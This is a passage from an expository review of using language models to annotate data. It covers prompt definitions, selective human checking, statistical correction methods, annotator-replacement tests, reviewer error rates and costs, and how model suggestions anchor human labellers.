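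*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) tested nine models on 1,000 texts from each of five datasets on toxic or hateful language. Each model first received only the name of the concept, then also the dataset's definition, examples or both. Adding the definition alone raised average accuracy by about two percentage points. Across all the expanded prompts, the models corrected only 34.8% of their initial mistakes. They corrected 51.8% of the mistakes they had made with 60 to 70% confidence, but only 20.8% of those made with confidence above 90%.

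To find out what each model already understood by a concept such as toxicity, Casanova and colleagues asked it to explain the concept and measured how close the explanation was in meaning to the dataset's definition. On the same dataset, models with closer explanations tended to label more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 across 54 pairs of model and dataset. Models that were better at reproducing the dataset's texts from memory did not tend to label more accurately. A project can compare models' explanations with its definition before it has any human labels, but a correlation of this size leaves much of the difference between models unexplained.

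The prompt still affected the models' labels. When the researchers gave them definitions borrowed from other datasets, the share of texts they marked was 7 to 12 percentage points too low with narrow definitions of hate speech and 13 points too high with a broad definition of toxicity in gaming. Average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout. A model's confidence therefore seems to reflect how clearly a text fits the instructions, and does not show whether the instructions are wrong.

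So a wrong definition changes the models' labels enough to distort the totals, but many of the original labels on individual texts stay the same. Some of those labels may be defensible. One borrowed definition gave slightly higher accuracy than the correct one (82.6% against 82.0%), which suggests that the datasets' own labels do not always follow the datasets' definitions. The models were fairly old (the largest dates from 2024), and newer ones may follow definitions more closely.

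### Choosing which labels to check

Projects that cannot check every label commonly check those with low confidence scores. In an invented example, a model labels 10,000 posts. Of these labels, 8,000 have high confidence scores, and 4% of them are wrong. The other 2,000 have low scores, and 25% of them are wrong. People check only the low-scoring labels and reduce the error rate among them to 8%. Some errors remain because reviewers also miss mistakes.

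| Invented example | Posts | Wrong before checking | Wrong after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident labels | 8,000 | 320 (4%) | 320 (4%) |
| Unsure labels | 2,000 | 500 (25%) | 160 (8%) |
| All labels | 10,000 | 820 (8.2%) | 480 (4.8%) |

The checking is efficient, since it removes 340 errors, about one for every six labels checked, whereas even a perfect reviewer would find only one error in every 25 confident labels. But 320 of the 480 remaining errors, two thirds, are among the labels that no person checked. These errors may also share a cause. If the model applies the definition wrongly, it may make the same mistake with high confidence in hundreds of similar posts.

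#### Disagreement between models

Another rule is to have two models label every item and have a person check only the items on which the models disagree. Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, used this rule to extract doctors' names, addresses and consulting hours from scanned French medical directories printed between 1887 and 1906. Two models from different companies read each page. If they gave the same text for a field, Yi accepted it; otherwise, a person looked at the scan and decided. A second pair of models and another person repeated the process separately. A final reviewer then settled the fields on which the two results differed.

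The method assumes the models make mistakes independently. If one model is wrong 8.7% of the time and the other 4.4%, both should be wrong on the same field about 0.087 × 0.044 = 0.4% of the time. Undetected errors should be rarer still, because two wrong answers pass only if they are identical. However, Yi's figures are error rates per word, and a field with several words is more likely to contain a mistake.

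On a test page with 380 fields, the first two people corrected 70 and 100 fields, and the final reviewer corrected 16. The final text had a word error rate of 0.3%, and two errors remained. In one, three models missed a faint accent in the name "Douvillé" and the fourth skipped the entry. In the other, both models in the first pair made the same mistake in a name broken by a hyphen, so that pair's reviewer never saw it. The models' mistakes were not independent in these places because they all read the same unclear print.

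Yi then applied the method to a larger set of pages and kept 60 of the 210 columns, leaving out those where the models often disagreed. The models in each pair agreed on more than 85% of the fields in these columns. A check of 60 randomly chosen fields on which the models agreed found no errors, but this is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%.

Mistakes that models share are likely to be a bigger problem for judgements, such as whether a text is toxic, than for transcription. Models learn from similar text, and Jiang and colleagues found that they often give similar answers to open-ended questions. Two models that misjudge toxicity in the same way will agree on the wrong label.

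#### Unreliable types of label

Some projects find that a model is reliable for one type of label and unreliable for another. Sserunjogi, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes*, studied 265 conversations in which programmers asked ChatGPT for help. People and a language model scored the programmers' prompts from 0 to 2 on three qualities. The model's scores matched people's most consistently for specificity, meaning how precisely the prompt described the task. The model scored prompts too low on context, such as whether they included code or error messages. Its scores were inconsistent for verification, meaning whether the prompt gave a way to check the answer.

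A project with these results could accept the model's scores for specificity and have people check the rest. If its context scores were always too low by about the same amount, the project might be able to adjust them instead of having people check them. To decide which scores people should check, a project must first collect enough human labels of each type to see where the model fails.

#### Random samples

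To estimate how many errors remain among the labels that people do not check, a project needs to check a random sample of them, because none of these rules shows that number. In the invented example, checking 200 of the 8,000 confident labels would find about eight errors on average. If it found eight, the project could estimate that between 2% and 8% of the confident labels are wrong. The check would fix only eight of the 320 errors, but the project could use the estimate to judge whether the others are numerous enough to worry about. If the eight errors resembled one another, the project could also search for more of the same kind.

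The people who check the sample should label it blind, without seeing the model's labels, because those labels can sway their judgement.

### Correcting an estimate with a random sample

A random sample of blind labels can also correct an estimate made from all the model's labels. Two closely related methods do this, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning, both of which date from 2023. In the simplest case, the calculation is:

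corrected average = model's average over all items + average of (human label − model label) over the sample

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model marks 30% of all posts in a collection as toxic. In a random sample, it marks 31% and people mark 24%. The average difference is 24 − 31 = −7 percentage points. Because the sample is random, the model should overestimate toxicity by about the same amount in the whole collection, so the corrected figure is 30 − 7 = 23%.

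The correction is worthwhile when the model usually agrees with people, because most of the differences are then zero and their average is more precise than the average of the people's labels. If the project had ignored the model and reported the people's 24% from a sample of 500 posts, the standard error, a measure of likely sampling error, would have been 1.9 points. If the model and the people disagree on 9% of the posts, the corrected figure has a standard error of 1.3 points, provided the whole collection is much larger than the sample. If they disagree on 25%, the standard error rises to 2.2 points, and the simple correction is worse than ignoring the model. More advanced versions reduce this problem by giving a poor model less weight.

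Design-based supervised learning allows a project to sample difficult posts for checking more often than others, as long as every post has a known, nonzero chance of selection. A checked post that had a 1% chance then counts ten times as much as one that had a 10% chance. But if people check only the low-confidence labels, posts with high-confidence labels have no chance of selection, and the project cannot use those checks to correct its estimate for the whole collection.

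These methods correct totals and averages, not the labels of individual posts. In the example, the project learns that the model marked too many posts as toxic, but not which ones. If the project trains a classifier on the model's labels, the classifier will still learn from the wrong labels.

### How model labels lead to false conclusions

Researchers often label texts to compare groups, and even a few errors can distort the comparison if they fall mostly on one group. Suppose people would mark 10% of posts from each of two parties as hostile. A model gives the same labels as people for the first party but wrongly marks an additional 4% of the second party's posts as hostile. If the parties post equally often, the model labels 98% of all posts correctly, but its labels show a false difference between the parties, with 10% of the first party's posts marked hostile and 14% of the second's.

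Baumann and colleagues measured how often this kind of thing happens. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, which gave 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with the human labels and with the model's labels, and checked whether both led to the same conclusion at the usual 5% significance level. They summarised the results in a single figure:

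risk of a wrong conclusion = (false differences + missed differences + reversed differences) / 2

The rate of false differences is a share of the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference. The rates of missed and reversed differences are shares of the hypotheses for which the human labels showed one. Dividing by two gives the two groups equal weight. For GPT-4o, the rates were 26.3% for false differences, 31.7% for missed ones and 4.3% for reversed ones, so the risk was about 31%. Other large models did about as well. The smallest models had a risk of about 50%, close to the 53% that the researchers got by assigning labels at random.

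The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some tasks on political ideology and framing. More accurate labels generally reduced it, but in one task on essays, labels with an F1 of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time. High agreement between human annotators did not predict a low risk. Error rates were highest, at up to about 70%, for results near the significance threshold.

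Choosing the model and prompt after seeing the results makes the problem much worse. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers fix these choices in advance and report every combination they try.

The researchers also tested whether adding some human labels could solve the problem. Without correction, combining human labels with the model's still produced false differences in 30 to 38% of cases. A correction similar to design-based supervised learning reduced the rate to the expected 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But corrections of this kind also raised the share of real differences that researchers missed by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels worked best on average,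 with an overall risk of about 20%. Whether items for people to label were chosen at random or because the model had low confidence in them mattered much less than how the labels were used.

These figures probably overstate the risk for a careful researcher. They are averages over every model and prompt in the test, including weak ones, and a result counts as wrong if it crosses the significance threshold in either direction, however small the change. Results based on a second set of human labels would sometimes cross it too. Stronger models have also appeared since. Still, even the best models in the test often gave the wrong answer, although the tasks were well established and the human annotators mostly agreed on how to label the texts.

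### When a model may replace an annotator

People disagree with one another, so a model that disagrees with them is not necessarily worse than they are. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test that takes this into account. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out each person in turn and compares how well the model and that person agree with the others on each item.

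The model can be somewhat worse than the person it would replace, because it is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues allow it to fall short by 10 percentage points if the annotators are crowdworkers, 15 if they are trained annotators and 20 if they are experts, who cost the most. The model passes if a statistical test shows, for at least half of the annotators, that it falls short by less than this allowance.

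In an invented example, the model agrees better with the others on 8 of 100 items, the left-out person agrees better on 12, and they tie on 80, so the model is 4 points behind. If the person is an expert, the allowance is 20 points and the model clearly falls within it, so it wins. If the person is a crowdworker, the allowance is 10 points, and the model does not win because 100 items are too few to rule out a true gap of more than 10 points. Because the same labels can pass or fail depending on the allowance, a project should choose it before seeing the results.

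Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some prompt. Including four worked examples in the prompt usually helped, but asking the model to reason step by step often made the results worse. Results also varied within a dataset. For images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on features related to colour, but the models performed poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. A project could use such results to decide which types of label to send to people.

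The test needs the same people to label many of the same items, which is often impossible with crowdworkers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of items and at least three human labels for each, then replaces one human label with the model's. With three labels per item, the model passes if the annotators' disagreement, measured as one minus Krippendorff's alpha, rises by no more than 10%. About 100 items are often enough.

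Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. Using the best of five kinds of prompt for each combination raised this to 95, or 47%, but gave each model several chances to pass. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task.

Both tests compare the model with human annotators, so if those annotators are careless or poorly trained, a model may pass because the standard is low. Calderon and colleagues therefore advise projects to report how well the annotators agreed. Omar and colleagues recommend their version only when alpha is at least 0.2. They also warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a minority of annotators, and suggest running the test separately for each group whose views matter. Baumann and colleagues found that even models that passed the alternative annotator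 test could still lead to wrong conclusions.

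## Which errors reviewers catch, and what checking costs

After a project chooses which drafts or suggested labels people will check, the quality of the data depends on how well they check them. Projects usually report how many items reviewers edited or discarded, but these counts do not show how many mistakes reviewers missed. To measure that, researchers have to give reviewers items whose correct answers the researchers already know.

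### What reviewers change and discard

*SynthBio*, the 2021 dataset of fictional biographies, is an early project with detailed counts. A language model listed a person's attributes, such as birthplace, parents and cause of death, and reviewers corrected the list. The model then wrote three biographies from each corrected list, and reviewers corrected those too. Yuan and colleagues reported these results:

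| | Attribute lists | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 2,793 | 8,304 |
| Discarded | 64 (2.3%) | 3,612 (43%) |
| Edited | 1,216 (44%) | 4,555 (55%) |
| Average review time | 154 seconds | 239 seconds |

Reviewers left only 137 biographies, less than 2%, as the model had written them. The lists of facts were easier to get right. They mainly had to be plausible, which ruled out, for example, someone dying before they were born or playing the saxophone before it was invented in the 1840s. A biography had to be fluent, include the facts on the list and add nothing that did not follow from them. It was also much longer, which left more room for mistakes. If every sentence had a 10% chance of containing a mistake, a ten-sentence biography would have a 65% chance of containing at least one.

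The drafts averaged 234 words and the finished biographies 112. Reviewers probably cut a lot of text, although they may also have discarded long drafts more often than short ones. Other edits were small but important, such as changing a pronoun to match the gender on the list.

Raters gave the finished biographies an average of 3.75 out of 4 for faithfulness to their lists, while biographies from Wikipedia scored 2.5 against the fact boxes on their own pages. Only one reviewer checked each draft, but the researchers also proofread the whole dataset.

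For MER-Bench, the 2026 collection of memes, Nie and colleagues had four annotators check each of 6,695 candidates. They accepted 16.8% without changes, 21.2% after minor revision and 8.5% after substantial rewriting, and removed 53.4%. About four fifths of the removed memes were unreadable, duplicates or unsuitable because of sensitive content, so most removals were not due to model errors. The other removed memes were hard to turn into a happier or calmer version.

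Of the 3,117 memes that Nie and colleagues kept, 36% had needed no changes, compared with 3% of the biographies in *SynthBio*. The models used for the memes were about four years newer, but a meme's caption is also much shorter than a biography, so the difference does not measure how much models have improved.

WANLI's revision rate is low partly because a revision counted only if both reviewers had made one. Liu and colleagues found that most revisions were small, and 74% changed the length of the sentence by no more than two words. About a fifth of the revisions to hypotheses changed a pronoun, often to make clear what it referred to.

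A reviewer's error rate is only meaningful for items that have a settled answer, and sometimes it is unclear whether a label is wrong. In a study by Liu and colleagues, two of the researchers separately relabelled 80 pairs that the two reviewers had labelled differently, and they agreed on only 49% of them. In one pair, the premise was that violent crime had dropped "by almost half" and the hypothesis was that it had not dropped by half. One reviewer took "almost half" to mean less than half and chose entailment, while the other took it to mean roughly half and chose contradiction.

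### An experiment with planted errors

Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 US crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports, a task with settled answers. Companies divide these emissions into three "scopes": direct emissions, emissions from purchased electricity, and other emissions along the supply chain. On each screen, workers saw a table and a figure for one scope and year, "according to the AI", and judged whether the figure was correct.

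The researchers wrote the figures by hand instead of using an AI, and deliberately included the kinds of mistakes they had seen a language model make on the same task. Experts had already worked out the right answers. Each participant checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven. Four of those had a wrong figure and three had a right one.

| Planted error | Share of participants who caught it |
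|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| A figure from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| A figure that did not meet the task's definition | 31% |

Participants could find the first two kinds of error by comparing the figure with the table. To catch the third, they had to apply rules, such as the requirement that a figure cover the whole company. These rules were in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen, but more than two thirds of participants still accepted the wrong figure.

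Participants also rejected correct figures. Only 21% accepted the correct figure for the phone maker BlackBerry. To recognise it as correct, they had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

Overall, participants judged about two thirds of the figures correctly. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so this is not much better than the 57% they would have scored by rejecting everything. They spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones, averaging 54 and 55 seconds respectively.

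The experiment used only ten tables, so each catch rate depends on very few examples and could have been quite different with another set. Because no group worked without the AI's suggestions, the experiment can't show how many mistakes came from seeing the AI's figure and how many from the table being hard to read.

#### Effort, first impressions, pay and attitudes

Beck and colleagues also tested four possible influences on reviewers, which they had registered in advance.

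Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. The researchers expected this extra work to discourage corrections, and these participants did reject fewer figures. They accepted more of the wrong ones but also rejected fewer of the right ones. Survey respondents behave similarly when they learn that a certain answer leads to more questions.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. In a simple comparison, participants who had to supply corrections were slightly more accurate (68% compared with 66%, a statistically significant difference). In a regression that also accounted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent, accuracy did not differ significantly. Neither result suggests that the requirement made people less accurate overall, and it mainly changed which mistakes they made. Where missed errors are the greater concern, Beck and colleagues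 suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those the first group rejects.

The researchers also made the first three suggestions all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. They expected this first impression to affect how people treated the later suggestions, but it made no meaningful difference. People may have judged each table afresh, or they may already have had an opinion of AI that three examples could not change.

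A bonus did not help either. Half of the participants could earn an extra £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win. But many participants seem to have been trying hard already, and a bonus can't give reviewers knowledge they lack.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall than sceptical participants, who rejected more figures, including some correct ones. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

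This result does not mean that projects should always hire sceptics. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these participants may explain the difference. Also, more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, which favoured anyone who tended to reject them. If only 5% had been wrong, the same tendency could have done more harm than good.

### When checking adds more errors than it removes

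Whether checking improves a dataset depends on how many drafts are wrong to begin with and on two error rates. Undercorrection is accepting a wrong draft, and its rate is the share of wrong drafts that reviewers accept. Overcorrection is changing a right draft, and its rate is the share of right drafts that they change. If reviewers always choose the right answer when they change a wrong draft, then:

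error after review = e × u + (1 − e) × o

Here, e is the share of drafts that are wrong, u is the undercorrection rate and o is the overcorrection rate. The first term gives the errors reviewers miss, and the second gives the errors they introduce.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, so the error rate e is 10%. Reviewers accept 40% of the wrong drafts and wrongly change 10% of the correct ones. They miss 40 errors and introduce 90, which leaves 130 wrong items. The error rate rises from 10% to 13%, even though the reviewers caught most of the original errors and left 90% of the correct drafts unchanged.

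To find the point at which checking makes no difference, set the error after review equal to e and solve for e:

break-even error rate = o / (1 − u + o)

In the example, this is 0.10 / (1 − 0.40 + 0.10), or about 14%. Checking helps if more than 14% of the drafts are wrong and does harm if fewer are. The next table shows what the same reviewers would do to better and worse drafts. The last column gives the overcorrection rate below which checking would help if they still missed 40% of the errors.

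| Wrong before review | Wrong after review | Overcorrection must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19% | 26% |
| 20% | 16% | 15% |
| 10% | 13% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 11.5% | 3.2% |
| 2% | 10.6% | 1.2% |

If a project keeps the same reviewers and procedure as models improve, checking may eventually make its data worse. When the drafts are very good, reviewers introduce nearly all the errors that remain after checking.

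In practice, the two rates would change too. Reviewers who rarely see mistakes may change less, and so overcorrect less but miss more errors. Better models may also stop making the mistakes that are easiest to spot. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment missed 69% of the errors that broke the task's definition. If a model made only errors of that kind, and reviewers still changed 10% of the correct drafts, the break-even error rate would be 24%.

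The formula's result is also slightly too favourable, because a reviewer may replace one wrong label with another. This can happen only when there are more than two labels or when the reviewer has to rewrite a text.

#### Measuring and reducing overcorrection

The number of changes reviewers make does not show whether they are helping. In the example with 10% of drafts wrong, reviewers change 150 of the 1,000 drafts, and 90 of those changes are mistakes. A project can measure both error rates by mixing in some drafts known to be right and others known to be wrong, as Beck and colleagues did.

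When most drafts are right, preventing overcorrection matters most. If 10% of drafts are wrong, there are nine right drafts for every wrong one, so reducing overcorrection by one percentage point prevents as many errors as reducing undercorrection by nine. Requiring reviewers to type in corrections therefore looks more attractive than it did in the experiment, because it may discourage them from changing a draft unless they are fairly sure.

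Another option is to change a draft only if two reviewers agree on the change, similar to the rule for revisions in WANLI. Suppose two people with the error rates from the example work independently. They would both change a right draft 1% of the time and both correct a wrong draft 36% of the time, so 64% of the original errors would remain. Of the 1,000 items, 73 would be wrong (64 remaining errors and 9 new ones), compared with 130 after a single review and 100 with no review. The real benefit would be smaller, because two people often misread the same item in the same way.

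Discarding doubtful drafts avoids introducing wrong labels. If the reviewers in the example discarded the drafts they would have changed, 850 would remain and 40 of them, or 4.7%, would be wrong. The reviewers would also have discarded 90 good drafts. If reviewers tend to discard good drafts because they are unusual or difficult, the dataset also becomes narrower and easier.

A second check can also catch accidents. In Yi's work on French medical directories, one of the two first-round reviewers left every field of an entry blank, although the models had read part of it correctly. This left the text with more wrong characters than before the review, though the share of wrong words fell to 3.0%. The final reviewer could restore the entry from the other reviewer's version, in which only 0.8% of the words were wrong.

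### What checking costs

Paying people to check data usually costs far more than running the model. Liu and colleagues spent $678 on WANLI's drafts and paid reviewers $0.12 for each pair they checked. Two reviews of each of the 118,724 pairs therefore cost about $28,500, or 42 times as much as the drafts.

The true cost was higher, because these sums leave out the work of finding and training reviewers. Three hundred people took a qualification test and 69 passed. The researchers also read the reviewers' work throughout the project and sent them individual feedback. The median reviewer earned $22.72 an hour at $0.12 per pair, and so spent about 19 seconds on each pair.

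Longer texts take much more time to review. Reviewing the biographies for *SynthBio* took an average of 239 seconds per draft, or about 550 hours in total. Because reviewers discarded many drafts, this comes to about seven minutes for each biography that Yuan and colleagues kept, excluding time spent on the attribute lists.

A project can save the most by having people check fewer items, as long as it chooses the right ones. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found errors in about 42% of the items in each of two published test sets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. Correcting these errors changed the estimated performance of language models by up to 23 percentage points.

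The researchers then used language models to choose the items most likely to be wrong for a person to review. With the best settings, accuracy reached 90% after the person had reviewed 20% of one test set and 5% of the other. The person could have fixed at most 5% of the items in the second set, so the language models presumably made most of the corrections there. This worked well because so many items were wrong. In a cleaner dataset, errors would be harder to find, and automatic corrections would be more likely to damage good items.

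### How much time suggestions save

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, tested whether people can check suggested labels faster than they can label items themselves. The participants were staff of the Global Terrorism Database, which records attacks reported in the news. For 212 sets of news articles, the staff filled in nine details, including the country, the target, the type of attack and the number of people killed. With suggestions from GPT-4o-mini, the staff needed 25% less time, and they adopted about 60% of the suggestions.

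A simple calculation helps to explain why the saving was smaller than the share of suggestions they adopted. If an annotator checks every suggestion, and starts again from scratch whenever one is wrong, then:

share of time saved = 1 − (time to check ÷ time to label from scratch) − share of suggestions rejected

People rejected 40% of the suggestions and saved 25% of their time, so checking a suggestion must have taken about 35% as long as finding the answer without help. This is a rough estimate, since a wrong suggestion can still be a useful starting point. Even a model whose suggestions are all correct saves little time if checking an answer takes almost as long as finding it.

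The staff adopted 92% of the model's suggestions for the country but only 40% for the location. Location is harder to define than country because it can mean anything from a region to a single building. For an attack in Myanmar, for example, the model gave the wider area, but the experts wanted the name of the village.

Other suggestions were wrong because they did not follow the database's conventions. The staff record an assassination with explosives as an assassination, but the model tended to label it a bombing. When Gu and colleagues added definitions to the prompt, the model's answers came closer to the experts' for six of the nine details.

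When the articles did not contain a detail, most of the models that Gu and colleagues tested still gave an answer about three-quarters of the time. An invented casualty figure, for example, is slow to check because the reviewer has to read all the articles to be sure that none of them mentions it.

The 25% saving also applies only to filling in the details. Before that, staff must work out which articles describe the same attack, and the models were much less reliable at this. The method that came closest to the experts' grouping exactly reproduced only 203 of their 371 sets.

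Several smaller studies found time savings of a similar size. *AnnoABSA* (2026) tested suggestions for a task in which annotators mark what a review comments on, such as the food or the service, and whether the opinion is positive or negative. The average time per example fell 30%, from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds, in a comparison with only eight pairs of measurements. The researchers also cite savings of 36% for labelling X-ray images and 73% for finding propaganda in tweets.

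In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), two annotators decided which of 24 emotions and other qualities applied to short Polish texts. They first checked a model's labels for 40 texts and later labelled texts without seeing any suggestions, which took about 50% longer. Practice can't explain the difference, because it would have made the later round faster.

Langner and colleagues kept the suggestions for another 160 texts, since the annotators had agreed only slightly less often without them. But the annotators had no definitions of the labels, so there was no way to tell whether the faster answers were as accurate. Another experiment with subjective labels found no savings.

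Time savings can grow as the suggestions get better. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), researchers built a program that marks the grammatical links between words in medieval Latin documents. An annotator corrected its output in nine rounds, and the researchers used the corrections to improve the program. The share of words that needed correction fell from 54% in the first round to between 14% and 18% from the fifth round on, and the time per sentence fell from 2.57 minutes in the first round to 0.50 in the last. Some of this gain probably came from the annotator's growing experience, but it's unclear how much, because nobody labelled comparable sentences without suggestions.

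The correction rate then stopped falling, partly because some of the Latin sentences allow more than one analysis. Annotators need time to choose between these analyses, even when the suggestions are better.

Suggestions help least when an annotator has to do most of the analysis to check them. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) studied annotation for FrameNet, a project that records which situation a word brings to mind and who or what plays each part in it. The verb "sell", for example, involves a seller, a buyer and goods. To check a suggestion, an annotator has to interpret the sentence, choose among many possible situations and check the label on every part. Suggestions reduced the average time by 1.99 minutes per sentence. The researchers considered this a small saving for such slow work, and concluded that speed was not the best reason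 to use suggestions.

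## How a model's suggestion changes reviewers' judgements and their agreement

Suggested labels can save time, but they can also change the labels that people choose. This is an example of anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. When reviewers accept labels they would not have chosen on their own, the dataset partly records the model's judgement, even though a person approved every item. Researchers can measure this effect by having some people label the same items without seeing the suggestions.

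### An experiment with 410 annotators

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara made this comparison in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) with 410 crowdworkers, who labelled excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main set came from small-group discussions in New York City in 2022 about vaccination and community support during the pandemic. Community workers had drawn up 20 themes, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Getting back to normal", and annotators selected all that applied to each excerpt. A smaller experiment used conversations from Boston before its 2021 mayoral election, with 41 themes.

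The researchers took 200 excerpts from each set, and five people labelled each excerpt in each condition. The control group saw no suggestions. For the New York excerpts, three other groups saw the themes GPT-4 had proposed. One group saw them in a line headed "Suggested tags", and another saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI. The third group saw GPT-4's choices already highlighted on the answer form. Annotators were free to ignore the suggestions, and nobody took part in more than one condition.

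Schroeder and colleagues then calculated how many of GPT-4's proposed themes the annotators had also chosen:

| Annotators who chose the theme | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The highlighted form produced the most unanimous choices. Overlap was high whether or not people knew the tags came from AI. With suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model, a majority chose 65% of the proposed themes.

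GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on a New York excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. But those who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task better. They did about as well as the control group on test questions that nearly everyone in a trial had answered the same way. These results show that the annotators were paying attention, but not that they judged the difficult excerpts well.

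### How assisted labels inflate a model's score

Researchers often test a model against labels that people have checked. If those people saw the model's own suggestions, the test is biased in its favour. Schroeder and colleagues measured this bias with F1, a score that depends on how many labels the model and the people have in common:

F1 = 2 × labels in common / (labels from the model + labels from people)

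F1 combines precision, the share of the model's labels that people also gave, with recall, the share of people's labels that the model also gave. In an invented example, a model assigns a theme to 20 excerpts, and people who haven't seen its labels assign the theme to 10. Six excerpts are in both sets, so F1 is 12 / 30 = 0.40. Other people then see the model's suggestions, accept 16 of the 20 and add two excerpts. F1 rises to 32 / 38 = 0.84, although the model's labels haven't changed.

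In the New York experiment, GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 across the 20 themes when scored against the control group's majority labels, and 0.79 when scored against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. For the theme "Health Education & Support", GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. For the theme about life after the pandemic, it stayed at 0.81, probably because people's understanding of the theme was already close to how GPT-4 applied it.

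The suggestions also changed which motives for vaccination appeared common among New Yorkers. The control group, which saw no suggestions, assigned "Basing decisions on data" to four of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest of three personal motives. The group that saw GPT-4's suggestions as text assigned it to 19, making it the joint second most common. A health department using the assisted labels might put more effort into publishing statistics than one using the control group's labels.

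The experiment cannot show which set of labels was better, because the excerpts had no correct answers to compare them with. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (an F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with the control group. The two models may apply the themes in a similar way that differs from most people's, or the crowdworkers' labels may have been inconsistent. In an earlier trial, the crowdworkers' agreement was low to medium, depending on the theme.

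### Experts and warnings

Experts also follow suggestions. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four specialists in international policy to analyse interviews about AI policy in India. In one part of the study, the experts assigned 20 topics to the paragraphs of four interviews. Each expert labelled one interview without suggestions and another with suggestions from GPT-4. Two experts labelled each interview, one with suggestions and one without.

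The average kappa between the experts and GPT-4 was 0.44 when the experts worked blind and 0.72 when they saw its suggestions. Agreement was higher with suggestions for all four interviews, and for one it was 0.84 instead of 0.37. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts also became much faster with suggestions, averaging 225 words a minute instead of 96, excluding one expert who was repeatedly interrupted. Four experts are too few to measure the size of the effect precisely.

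Suggestions also affected which topics the experts thought of. Before the labelling, two of them drew up a list of 27 topics without help. The other two started from GPT-4's list of 22 and cut it to 12, mostly by merging or deleting topics. Some of this difference may have come from which interviews each expert read.

All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, including five that GPT-4 had missed completely. One of the five, advocacy by civil society groups, covered about 16% of the material. The experts also insisted on including policing and surveillance, which covered only 6%. If all four had started from GPT-4's list, they might have left out some of these topics, and no one could have detected the gap from the finished data.

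Warning people about anchoring would be a simple remedy. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tested such a warning in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, with six analysts and 12 school improvement plans, in which Missouri head teachers set goals for their schools. Each analyst labelled some plans without suggestions, some with a model's suggestions, and some with suggestions and an instruction to be sceptical of them because of anchoring.

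| | Blind | Suggestions | Suggestions and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Kappa between analysts | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

Suggestions raised agreement with the model by about 19 percentage points, and the warning lowered it by only two. The analysts also worked fastest after the warning, which does not suggest more careful checking. However, they all reviewed the plans with the warning last, so practice may explain the speed. With only six analysts, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the warning.

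A warning also gives people no information about which suggestions are wrong. Its effect may depend on who receives it, because Beck and colleagues found that people with a more favourable view of AI accept more wrong suggestions.

### Why agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Projects often treat high agreement between annotators as a sign of good data, and a model's suggestions can raise it sharply. In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025), three annotators identified propaganda techniques in text. All three chose the same detailed label in 7.6% of cases without suggestions and 47.9% with them. The researchers presented this as an improvement. But giving several people the same suggestion raises their agreement, as Schroeder and colleagues point out, and agreement can rise even while the labels get worse.

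Suppose two annotators answer a yes/no question about many items, and the right answer is "yes" for half of them. Each annotator is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct, and they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (0.80 × 0.80) + (0.20 × 0.20) = 0.68

Each annotator says "yes" half the time, so they would agree on 50% of items by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36.

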